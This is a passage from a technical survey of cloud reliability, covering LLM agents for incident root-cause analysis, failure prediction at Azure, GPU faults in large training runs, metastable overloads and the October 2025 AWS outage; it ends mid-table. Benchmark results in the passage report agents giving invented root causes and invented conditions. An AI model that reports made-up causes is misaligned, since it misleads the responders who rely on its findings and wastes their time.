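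Scores have risen since then. LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%, about three times the original best. This is the site's only entry for OpenRCA, so it doesn't show how other current models would do, and newer models have come out since. *DataTrace* (2026) also reports that strong models solve well under half of the cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) sorts the mistakes of five models on the full benchmark into twelve types. The most common types affected strong and weak models alike and persisted when the prompts were changed, so better models may not be enough to close the gap.

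Some of the remaining cases may have no answer that an agent could find. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, a blog post from a company that sells diagnostic software, examines several. In one, the official answer is a processor overload on a component called IG01. The telemetry for IG01 looks almost identical to that of its neighbour IG02, and IG01's latency fell during the incident. A careful investigator would report that the evidence doesn't distinguish the two, and the benchmark would score that answer as wrong. A few examples don't show how common such cases are, but they mean that a perfect score might require some lucky guesses.

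Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, audited several diagnostic benchmarks and warned that the method with the best score averaged across systems may not be the best on a particular system. An operator choosing a tool should look at results from the system most like their own.

### The right service for the wrong reason

An agent could correctly name the payment service in our incident and still explain the failure as a surge in demand. It would get full marks on most benchmarks, but an operator who trusted the explanation would add more copies of the service instead of rolling back the release. Operators need to know the causal chain as well as the faulty service, because the chain determines which repair will work.

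*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that many studies score an agent's explanation by comparing it with a reference text, which can hide a partly wrong diagnosis. For example, "payment slowed down because memory filled" and "memory filled because payment slowed down" use nearly the same words but reverse cause and effect.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, therefore built a set of 500 failures in which the chain itself is labelled. They started from faults that experimenters had injected, where the cause was known, and traced the effects forward step by step to the symptom. This avoided working backwards from symptoms to a cause, which is the task that agents find hard. For the payment incident, the method would mean injecting the memory leak, then checking that memory use rose, that payment calls slowed, and that the delay reached checkout.

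On average across the 11 frontier language models tested, the agents named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases. In 61.5%, they also connected that service to the symptom by a verified causal path. They gave exactly the right set of root causes in only 20.7%.

The two lower figures measure different shortcomings. The fall from 76.0% to 61.5% comes from unsound explanations, which accompanied about one in five correctly named causes. The fall to 20.7% comes from answers that were incomplete or included something wrong. An operator who acted on these might fix one cause and leave another unfixed.

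An agent that gives an unsound chain may have followed the evidence properly but reported it carelessly, so the chain does not prove that the agent guessed. The labels also depend on injected faults. Nobody knows the cause of a real outage in advance, so the same method cannot show whether agents do better or worse there.

Lu and colleagues studied the chains in more detail. Seven of the eight researchers also worked on OpenRCA 2.0, so their study is not independent confirmation. They used 500 failures in the Train Ticket booking system, taken from the RCABench benchmark. The benchmark's paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), had found that in most older test cases the faulty service also showed the strongest symptom. This supports the suspicion that simple anomaly rankings do well partly because those tests are easy.

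For each failure, Lu and colleagues drew a reference graph of the services that the fault reached and the links along which it spread. They then compared it with the graph that the agent reported, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (links in both graphs) / (links in the agent's graph + links in the reference graph)

For example, a fault might spread from payment to checkout, and from checkout to the shop's front page. If the agent reports that it spread from payment to checkout and from database to checkout, one link matches and the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. A similar score compares the services. The table gives both scores for the cases in which the agent named the right service. The language models are Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the frameworks are the software that turns a model into an agent.

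| Framework | Model | Right service named | F1 for services, when right | F1 for links, when right | Average rounds of queries | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 | not reported | $0.04 |
| OpenRCA's agent | Qwen | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 6.4 | $0.05 |
| TaskWeaver | Qwen | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 13.7 | $0.09 |
| Claude Code | Qwen | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 53.6 | $0.18 |
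| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 44.7 | $0.21 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 31.2 | $4.64 |

Agents are better at finding the affected services than at working out how the fault spread between them. Changing the model in ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet raised the share of correct services from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the causal chains behind the correct answers hardly improved. A benchmark that checks only the services would therefore overstate the improvement in diagnosis.

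Sonnet's advantage over Qwen was greatest when the fault was far from the alarm. With Qwen, accuracy fell from 85.5% when the fault was two steps away to 57.1% when it was five steps away, while with Sonnet it stayed between 85.7% and 96.8%.

Similar problems appear outside this group's work. *DataTrace* cites AgentLens, a study of coding agents. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests had reached the correct fix by a chaotic or unchecked route. Zhao and colleagues describe ORCA-bench, which gives coding agents 1,079 on-call tasks on a live system. According to the survey, agents gave invented causes in up to 40% of cases. That figure is the worst result, and it comes from a single test system. An invented cause can take up more of a responder's time than no answer, because someone has to rule it out.

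### Do agents win by gathering more evidence?

Zhao and colleagues report that agents with tools often beat assistants that only retrieve documents because they obtain more evidence, not because they reason better over the same evidence. If this is right, an operator should spend money on telemetry and good query tools before paying for a stronger model.

Some of the results in the table support the claim. With the same Qwen model, the three frameworks that kept querying as evidence came in (ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Code and AIQ) named the right service in 77.6% to 79.6% of cases. OpsAgent, which reasons from a prepared summary of the telemetry instead of making its own queries, did so in 45.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to OpsAgent, because Lu and colleagues had to leave out a training component that does not work with hosted models.

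But the amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. Within ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet did better than Qwen with about a third fewer rounds of queries, and failed runs were longer than successful ones with both models. Sonnet more often checked the resources of a specific named component (82.8% of runs, against 16.6% for Qwen) and followed up on the previous result (54.3% of rounds, against 24.9%). Choosing a good query requires understanding the last answer, so gathering evidence and reasoning about it are hard to separate in a loop like this.

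Lu and colleagues examined all 104 of Qwen's failed runs in ThinkDepth.ai and all 50 of Sonnet's. Qwen had skipped the check on a named component's resources in about 66 of its failures (63.5%), and Sonnet in 17 (34%). Sonnet's most common mistake was misreading the telemetry, for example by confusing the caller's side of a call with the other service's side. Sonnet made this mistake in fewer runs than Qwen (43 against 64), but in a larger share of its failures (86% against 61.5%), which more often came after it had gathered the right evidence. Sonnet also invented a condition that was not on the permitted list in 41 cases, about twice as many as Qwen.

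Microsoft's original OpenRCA results come closer to a direct test, because they compare the same model as an agent that gathers its own telemetry and with a selection of telemetry placed in its prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better as an agent (11.34% against 5.37%), while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse (2.69% against 7.16%). Being able to gather evidence helped only if the model could make use of it. Both models are old, and the comparison should be repeated with current ones.

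Some designers have concluded that the language model should not gather the evidence itself. *EviRCA* (2026) calls free exploration of raw telemetry costly and unstable. In its design, a fixed program detects and extracts the anomalies, and the language model does only the final reasoning. This makes the diagnosis somewhat more repeatable, but limits it to the kinds of evidence the program was written to extract.

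Lu and colleagues still let the agent explore freely but added two aids. One gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query, so that it overlooks less. The other reminds it of common mistakes at the start and makes it check its draft answer against the evidence at the end. On the 400 incidents from the repeatability test, the profile alone raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, the checks alone by 4.1, and both together by 9.0, to 52.5%. Help with finding evidence therefore improved accuracy about as much as help with judging it. On another set of failures, the two aids together did not significantly reduce the confusion over what the telemetry meant.

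Dalal and colleagues also report a large improvement after connecting four agents to Causely, their company's product. On a fault in a demonstration application with 24 services, accuracy rose from 75% to 100% and the number of tool calls fell by 78%. One of the queries that Causely offers returns the root causes it has already worked out, so the agents were partly passing on the product's own diagnosis. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that more queries lead to better diagnoses. The study consists of 72 runs, including those on the healthy application, and its faults were injected. It shows that a correct diagnosis from Causely saves an agent work, but not how often Causely would be correct in a customer's system.

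These results support a narrower claim than the survey's. Agents that can query telemetry have an advantage over those that can't, but the size of that advantage depends on how well the model chooses its queries and interprets the answers. Improving the model makes better telemetry more useful to the operator, and vice versa.

### Investigators in production

Companies already use language-model agents to investigate real incidents, mostly with read-only access. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems and found deployments or user studies for 12 of them, though many of these systems only give advice and do not choose their own queries. RCAgent, which chooses its own queries, is part of a workflow at Alibaba Cloud and returns a likely cause, the evidence, a proposed solution and the team responsible. FLASH diagnoses recurring incidents at Microsoft. Its developers evaluated it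 on 250 production incidents and had the incidents' owners judge the results, but they replaced the output of its tools with prepared responses. The evaluation was therefore a weak test of how FLASH handles live queries that fail or return incomplete data.

Several systems, including KRCA, also store findings or procedures for use in later investigations. Zhao and colleagues caution that these records are based on what happened in the investigation, without a check that the diagnosis was right. If an agent wrongly blamed a surge in demand for the payment incident, it could later retrieve that diagnosis as support for the same mistake. None of the studies in the survey shows that a stored record made a repeat incident easier to resolve.

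Evidence from production is also scarce in the wider field. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) used a language model to classify 1,794 studies of reliability and scaling from their titles and abstracts. Of the 1,003 whose setting was clear, 15.8% used production data or deployments, and most of the rest used prototypes or testbeds. The review lists dependable operation by agents as one of the main gaps.

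None of the 22 audited systems has been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. A fall in average diagnosis time after an agent is deployed is weaker evidence, because the telemetry, the staff and the mix of incidents may all change over the same months. An operator could get stronger evidence by giving responders the agent's findings in a random half of incidents and comparing the time to a confirmed cause with and without them. The measured time would have to include any spent ruling out the agent's wrong answers.

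## Predicting that a component will fail

In the payment incident, someone watching memory use could have warned of the problem before any customer noticed. Operators want similar warnings about hardware, so that they can empty a server before its disk fails. Component prediction estimates the probability that a particular disk, server, network link or accelerator will fail within a stated period, such as the next seven days.

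Predicting component failure differs from anomaly detection, which concerns the present. A healthy server may look abnormal because its workload is unusual, and a disk wearing out at the usual rate may look normal until shortly before it fails. Component prediction also differs from predicting the failure of a whole system, which can collapse under a self-sustaining overload while every component still works.

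Some failures, such as a digger cutting through a cable, give no warning. In *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) write that a failure can be predicted only if it is not abrupt and telemetry records the decline that leads to it. Worn-out parts and slow memory leaks can meet both conditions.

### Rare failures and false alarms

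Suppose that 100 of an operator's 100,000 servers fail on a given day. A predictor catches 80% of the failures (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy servers (its false-alarm rate). It flags 80 servers that will fail and 999 that won't. Its precision, the share of warnings that are true, is

80 / (80 + 999) = 7.4%

That is about twelve false alarms for every true one, because healthy servers outnumber failing ones by 999 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. To get one false alarm per true warning, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, since a program that never predicted a failure would be right about 99.9% of the servers, compared with 99.0% for this predictor.

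Precision also depends on how common failures are in the test data. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, tested predictors on data with roughly one failure for every hundred healthy cases. At that rate, the predictor above would have a precision of about 45%. Its precision would be much lower for an operator whose servers fail ten times less often.

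A longer window helps because more servers fail in a week than in a day. With 700 failures in seven days and the same error rates, precision would rise to 36%. But the error rates would probably rise too, since signs of trouble are fainter longer before a failure. Levy and colleagues chose a seven-day window because, beyond that, the telemetry of servers that later failed did not differ significantly from that of healthy ones.

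### When a warning is worth acting on

A precision of 7% may still be good enough, depending on what the operator does about a warning. Let p be the probability that a server fails, and L the loss if it fails and nobody has acted. Acting costs C whether or not the server would have failed, and it reduces the loss from a failure to R. The expected cost is pL without action and C + pR with it. Acting is therefore cheaper when

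p × (L − R) > C

The operator should intervene when the probability of failure, p, exceeds C / (L − R), where C is the cost of intervening and L − R is the loss avoided.

Suppose a server runs 16 virtual machines (VMs), and a failure would interrupt all of them. The operator could use live migration, which copies a running VM to another server with only a brief pause. If migration would rescue 12 of the VMs, and the pauses together are as bad as half an interruption, the threshold for migrating is a failure probability of 0.5 / 12, or about 4%. A 7% chance of failure therefore justifies the move. Rebooting the server would interrupt all 16 VMs for certain, so it could never be justified if only interruptions are counted.

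The rule needs a failure probability for each server, which precision can't provide because it is an average over all the flagged servers. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the servers given a 10% chance of failing actually fail.

Acting on each warning can also become more disruptive as the number of warnings rises. If the operator in the example took every flagged server out of use for a week, up to 7,500 servers could be idle at any time. Losing each further server would then be more disruptive, because spare capacity would be running out.

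### Why preventive action spoils the data

Once an operator has moved the workloads off a server and sent it for repair, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. If customers notice nothing, the action may have worked or the warning may have been false.

Operators regularly retrain their predictors on recent data. If that data counts every unverifiable case, which Li, Ma and colleagues call an "uncertain positive", as a failure, the next model learns from the last one's false alarms. At Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 78.22% to 57.46% over four weekly periods despite retraining before each one. The researchers attribute the fall to mitigation, although changes in hardware and software over the same weeks could explain part of it.

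Uptake reduces the harm from missing labels by treating each uncertain case in training as both a failure and a non-failure, but it can't recover the labels. It achieved an F1 score of 69.33% at Azure, about 5% better than the best alternative.

The operator also needs to know whether the action helped. Comparing the servers that the operator emptied with those left alone would be misleading, because the emptied ones already showed more signs of trouble. The same flaw in the autoscaler's records made extra copies of a service look harmful.

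The operator can solve both problems by emptying a random selection of the servers that have the same warning and leaving the rest alone. Apart from this, the two groups differ only by chance, so the difference in their later interruptions estimates the effect of emptying a server. The untouched group also shows how many of the warnings were true. The drawback is that some of the untouched servers will fail while customers are using them.

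A bandit algorithm reduces this drawback. It favours actions that have worked well so far but occasionally tries the others. Because it records the probability of each choice, analysts can correct for the uneven groups. If the algorithm had a 10% chance of leaving a server alone and did so, that server counts as ten in the analysis.

### Narya, a system that experiments with its own actions

Levy and colleagues describe an Azure server that a predictor gave a 70% chance of failing. Azure took no action, and 31 hours later the server crashed, taking 17 VMs offline, including one that Azure had placed there after the warning. A restart failed, and it took 74 minutes to recreate the VMs on another server. Later diagnosis suggested that the disk was at fault.

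Narya, which began running at Azure in June 2019, is designed to prevent such cases. It predicts failures using 51 rules written by engineers and a machine-learning model. One rule can flag a server whose processor reports an internal error twice in 30 days. The model combines more than 2,000 features, drawn from over 100 kinds of measurement, into a probability of failure. It flags a server when this probability exceeds 0.5, a threshold that would be ideal only if acting did half as much harm as the failure it prevented.

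Narya can then choose from a fixed list of actions, mostly in preset combinations:

| Action | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Provides a baseline for comparison | The server may fail with VMs on it |
| Avoid | Places new VMs elsewhere where possible | Existing VMs stay at risk |
| Block | Places no new VMs on the server | Uses up spare capacity |
| Live migration | Moves running VMs with a brief pause | Some VMs are not eligible, and moves can fail |
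| Soft reboot | Reloads the host's operating system but preserves the VMs | Pauses the VMs and may not succeed |
| Service healing | Disconnects VMs and moves them to healthy servers | Interrupts the VMs |
| Diagnosis | Shuts the server down for inspection | Removes the whole server |

Before Narya, Azure responded to every warning by blocking new VMs, trying live migration, waiting seven days, forcing out any remaining VMs and sending the server for repair. Narya instead runs a randomised experiment for each type of warning and counts the VM interruptions that follow each combination of actions. A server flagged twice in the same experiment gets the same action both times, since its condition on the two occasions is likely to be related. Narya starts counting at the decision so that it includes interruptions that occur while a slow action is waiting to begin.

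Identifying the best action took 12 to 140 days in these experiments, with a median of 29.5 days, and two were inconclusive. For some warnings, Narya uses a bandit method called Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best.

The experiments sometimes gave results the engineers did not expect. Of the servers that reported a certain disk-controller error and had no other warning, 85% failed within a week, most of them within hours. Emptying such servers at first showed little of the expected benefit over doing nothing, because few VMs could migrate off a dying disk. The experiment took months to show a reduction in interruptions of about 28%, mostly because blocking kept new VMs away while short-lived ones finished. The engineers then tried soft reboots, but all 51 attempts failed.

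All this happens without a diagnosis. *Deoxys* (2024), which applies causal inference to the same choice of action, notes that root-cause analysis can take hours or days, which is far too long for customers on an unhealthy server to wait.

Levy and colleagues' main result from Narya's 15 months in production is a 26% reduction in VM interruptions. This figure comes from nine experiments in March 2020 and covers only the hardware-related failures that Narya targets. In most months, the reduction was between 20% and 40%. Narya was compared with Azure's old fixed response, which also acted on predictions, so the 26% measures the benefit of choosing better actions and is little evidence of the benefit of prediction itself. Always choosing the best of the tested actions would have reduced interruptions by 35%.

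Narya's predictors had a precision of 79.49% and a recall of 50.7%, so about half of the relevant failures came without a useful warning. The precision may be slightly too high, because it counts a prediction as correct if Narya emptied the server and a later diagnosis confirmed the suspected fault, even though the server might have run for months more.

Narya is limited partly by its dependence on other people's work. An outdated rule can suddenly flag many healthy servers, so Narya caps how many it acts on at once. Narya once failed to detect a change in the format of some operating-system signals, which a separate monitor later caught. Interruption counts don't capture other kinds of harm, so the team watches customers' support tickets, and people still review the experiments.

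The bandit also needs limits. When the researchers simulated the disk-controller case without safeguards, the bandit settled on a single action in 27% of runs, and in about a fifth of those runs that action was the worst one. Narya therefore keeps a minimum probability of choosing actions that currently look poor, typically 5% or 10%.

Microsoft has since built Narya's methods into a larger system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which became operational in 2024 and also covers AI workloads. Its bandits can account for each server's circumstances. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues credit it with a further reduction in reboots of over 36% in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*. This is the company's own figure, and their blog post does not explain how they measured it.

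### One failed chip in a synchronised job

When a cloud server fails, it mostly affects the customers using that server. In a synchronised AI training job, one failed GPU (the most common type of accelerator) can stop all the others, because they exchange results after each step. The operator then restarts the job from its last checkpoint, or saved state.

The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which records 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or an average of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives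 the exact GPU count as 16,384 and reports Meta's breakdown by cause, in which faulty GPUs account for 30.1% and their high-bandwidth memory for 17.2%.

Other papers often cite a shorter interval. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours as the interval between hardware failures, but that is the interval between all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

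The Llama 3 figures imply one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours (3.1 hours times 16,384 GPUs). If 100,000 GPUs failed at the same rate, the interval would be

50,700 / 100,000 = 0.507 hours, or about 30 minutes

If GPUs, along with their share of servers and network, fail independently and at a constant rate, the chance of running for a given hour without interruption is 72% for the Llama 3 job and 14% for a job with 100,000 GPUs.

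Other published failure rates vary widely. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that Meta's jobs with 1,024 GPUs lasted 7.9 hours on average. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the typical time between failures of a single GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. The table scales each figure to 100,000 GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job.

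| Basis | GPU-hours per interruption | Interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | 8,100 | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta job, 32,000 GPUs | 83,500 | 50 minutes |
| Failures of the GPU alone | 80,000–100,000 | 48–60 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, just over a third of what their 32,000-GPU job would suggest. The half-hour figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but too rough for precise planning.

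The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers. A server that has failed once in this way is more likely than its neighbours to do so again, so past failures are a useful predictor. Meta now aggressively isolates malfunctioning GPUs. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause of interruptions, fell to fourth place, at 7.4%, which Meta attributes to this isolation and to fixes for specific faults.

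The assumption that servers fail independently also affects how many spares to keep. On that basis, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps enough to cover the 99th percentile of simultaneous failures. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 1,200 servers would need seven spares. A power fault that took out ten servers at once would exhaust them, though Wan and colleagues consider such events extremely rare.

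### Finding the machine that stopped the job

Prediction misses many failures, so operators of training clusters put much of their effort into finding faulty machines quickly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reported that developers still usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand. ByteDance has since automated most of this work with a system called ByteRobust. Over three months, it identified 38,236 failures with a clear error signal across the company's training platform and 5,948 without one, mostly jobs that had stopped making progress.

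A hung job is hard to diagnose because every GPU is waiting for another. ByteRobust compares what the training processes on each machine are doing. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point in the program, so the outliers may be faulty. ByteRobust then removes the entire group of machines that the outliers all belong to, even if most of the group is healthy. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of testing showed that two of them had defective chips.

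Under the threshold rule, removing four healthy machines is worthwhile if it keeps thousands of GPUs from standing idle while engineers look for the exact fault. ByteRobust kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work up to 97% of the time.

Meta's tool is designed to be more exact. It collects data on the exchanges between GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, it builds a graph of which GPU is waiting for which, and follows the links to a GPU that isn't waiting for another. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by injecting about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. The tests used jobs with hundreds of GPUs and faults that made the job hang, so the result may not hold for other faults or for jobs a hundred times larger.

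### Slow machines and silent errors

A machine that slows down without failing is called a straggler. If one GPU takes 10% longer on each step and the other 16,383 have to wait for it, the job loses about as much work as if 1,500 GPUs had been switched off. *MCCL* (2026) notes that such slowdowns can last for thousands of steps, which makes them a serious bottleneck.

Stragglers are hard to find because they slow down all the other GPUs. Meta's tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time in the exchanges, because the slowest GPU reaches each exchange last, when the others are already waiting. Some slowdowns are not faults. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the midday heat affected how fast the GPUs ran.

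Silent data corruption is worse, because the hardware produces a wrong result and reports no error. Since GPUs combine their results after every step, one corrupted value can spread to the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from this cause during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and a Google estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures include only detected corruption, so the true numbers may be higher.

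Salpekar and colleagues describe a model with two trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The values of 32 neighbouring parameters suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers identified the server that held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Such investigations took several hours to several days. To speed them up, Meta repeats the same training steps on a server, with every source of randomness removed, and checks whether the results differ.

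ByteRobust can narrow the search for a faulty machine when ordinary tests find nothing. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is corrupting data. ByteRobust divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines and replays a smaller version of the job on each group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 shows the error, the faulty machine is one of those four. ByteRobust then regroups all 24 machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six. If the error now appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine must be number 13, the only one in both groups.

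The replay method works only if the fault recurs in both replays, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to reproduce a fault. It also assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case. ByteDance rarely needs the method, which resolved only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs. Removing a machine after a simple health check resolved 32.52%, and retrying resolved 22.70%.

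### Restarting less of the job

A failed job must restart even when the diagnosis is perfect, and restarts take longer as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to ten minutes on about 100,000 GPUs. Reconnecting the GPUs alone took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and each one stops training for ten minutes, the cluster trains for only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

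Their solution is to divide the cluster into replicas, each of which trains a full copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue without it. In a test with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, the whole job stood still for about three minutes per failure. For another seven minutes, 11 of the 12 replicas would be working, which gives

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

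The 80% figure was calculated from a single short test, not measured over weeks of training. The researchers also found no significant effect of losing replicas on the finished model, but they had to test this with much smaller models on 256 GPUs.

Other designs may bring similar improvements. *SPARe* (2026) combines checkpoints with redundant computation and reports a 40–50% gain in training time, but only in a simulation of a 600,000-GPU cluster. According to *FailBench* (2026), no earlier study had compared recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures, so operators have had little basis for choosing one.

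Fast recovery also changes when a prediction is worth acting on. In a fully synchronised job, replacing a suspect server means a restart, which takes most of the time that an unexpected failure would waste. If a restart takes ten minutes and a failure wastes another five through late detection and lost work, replacing the server just after a checkpoint saves time on average only if its chance of failing is above 10/15, or 67%. More frequent checkpoints raise this threshold because a failure destroys less work, and ByteRobust can save a checkpoint after every step.

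The operator can avoid most of the lost time by waiting to replace the suspect server until something else stops the job. With 100,000 GPUs, that will probably happen within the hour, and the replacement then adds almost nothing to the delay. ByteRobust already handles non-urgent software updates this way, holding them until the next interruption or for 24 hours by default.

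## Anticipating failures that belong to the whole system

A system can fail even when every part works as designed, so replacing suspect servers in time would not prevent every outage. In a cascade, one part's failure overloads the parts that take over its work. If five servers each run at 85% of capacity and one stops, the other four have to run at 106%. If one of those then fails, the remaining three have to run at 142%.

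A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger is gone because a feedback loop sustains it. The payment incident would have become one if checkout's retries had kept the payment service overloaded after the rollback.

Controllers, the programs that adjust a system automatically, can also work against each other. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that began when a data centre's air conditioning crashed. A processor overheated, so a thermal manager put its machine to sleep. The load balancer, which distributes work among machines, treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work. The machine kept overheating, and the cycle repeated indefinitely.

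### How an overload outlives its trigger

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave a common framework for outages that engineers had called retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion. In this framework, a stable system has a load low enough that it recovers from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system also works normally, but a trigger can start a feedback loop that it cannot escape. Brooker (2021) wrote on his blog that he thought the paper overstated its novelty, since such problems are well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

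Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. A client that gets no answer within one second tries again, up to three attempts in total. The server processes attempts in order of arrival, including those from clients that have given up.

1. The server stops for three seconds. Nobody gets an answer, so every client retries. By the third second, 800 first attempts, 800 second attempts and 800 third attempts are arriving each second, or 2,400 in total.
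2. The server comes back with its full capacity of 1,000 a second. By now 4,800 attempts are waiting, which is nearly five seconds of work.
3. Each new attempt waits behind them for more than a second. By the time the server reaches it, the client has given up on it. The server is completely busy and nobody gets a useful answer, so clients keep sending 2,400 attempts a second.

The service stays down although the original problem lasted three seconds. To recover, it needs a load L at which it can keep up even if every request takes three attempts:

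3 × L < 1,000, so L < 333

The service therefore has a hidden limit of about 333 requests a second, below its apparent limit of 1,000, and is vulnerable at loads between the two. Recovery can also be slow. If operators wait a minute after the server returns and then cut the load to 300 requests a second, about 89,000 attempts are in the queue and the server needs 15 minutes to clear them. Engineers restart servers in such outages partly because a restart empties the queue.

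A shorter stoppage would have done no harm. If the server had stopped for half a second, 400 requests would have been waiting, and it would have answered them all before any client retried. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, likewise found in their experiments that whether a vulnerable system enters a metastable failure depends on how vulnerable it is and on the size and duration of the trigger.

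The calculation assumes that the overloaded server's work is wasted. If the server still answered 1,000 attempts a second in time, the overload could not last, because only 800 requests a second need an answer. In an intermediate case, where overload wastes 30% of the server's work and every attempt is equally likely to fail, the load settles at 1,400 attempts a second. Half the attempts fail, and one request in eight never gets an answer.

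The most direct remedy is therefore to stop wasting work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest putting retries in a separate queue so that the server answers original requests first. Clients can also wait longer before each retry, which gives the server time to catch up but delays their answers.

Retries are only one such loop. Huang and colleagues distinguish between loops that add work and loops that reduce capacity, and describe a case at Twitter caused by garbage collection. In slides from 2024, Charapko explains that a longer queue fills memory, which leads to more garbage collection, which leaves less processor time for the queue.

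Operators could avoid these failures by keeping load below the hidden limit, but that would be expensive. The service in the example would need capacity for more than 2,400 requests a second to handle 800 safely. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that handles 90% of the traffic, the system can serve 3,000, but if the cache fails at that load, the database faces ten times its capacity. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible.

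### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer look up the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* gives enough detail to reconstruct the causal chain, which began in DNS, the system that translates a service's name into network addresses.

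1. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for DynamoDB's addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans to DNS. Before starting, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.
2. One Enactor ran into unusually long delays. In the meantime, the Planner wrote many newer plans and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor then started deleting old plans. At the same moment the slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
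4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which had just gone live, and so emptied DynamoDB's DNS record. It also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.
5. The EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes. The renewal needs DynamoDB, so leases began to expire. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not launch new ones on a server without a lease.
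6. Engineers restored the DNS record at 2:25 am. The lease manager then tried to renew leases across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and it queued them again. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". No recovery procedure existed. From 4:14 am, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease.
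7. The system that sends network settings to new virtual machines now had a large backlog. Machines started without working connections until 10:36 am.
8. Load balancers tested some of these machines before their network settings arrived. The tests alternately failed and passed, so healthy capacity kept dropping out of service and returning. This overloaded the testing system, and its delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 am.

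AWS restored the DNS record in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 more hours. Automatic recovery mechanisms caused much of the damage during that time.

The next table marks which links engineers could have foreseen. These are judgements made with hindsight, based on the mechanisms that AWS describes.

| Link in the chain | Foreseeable? | Method |
|---|---|---|
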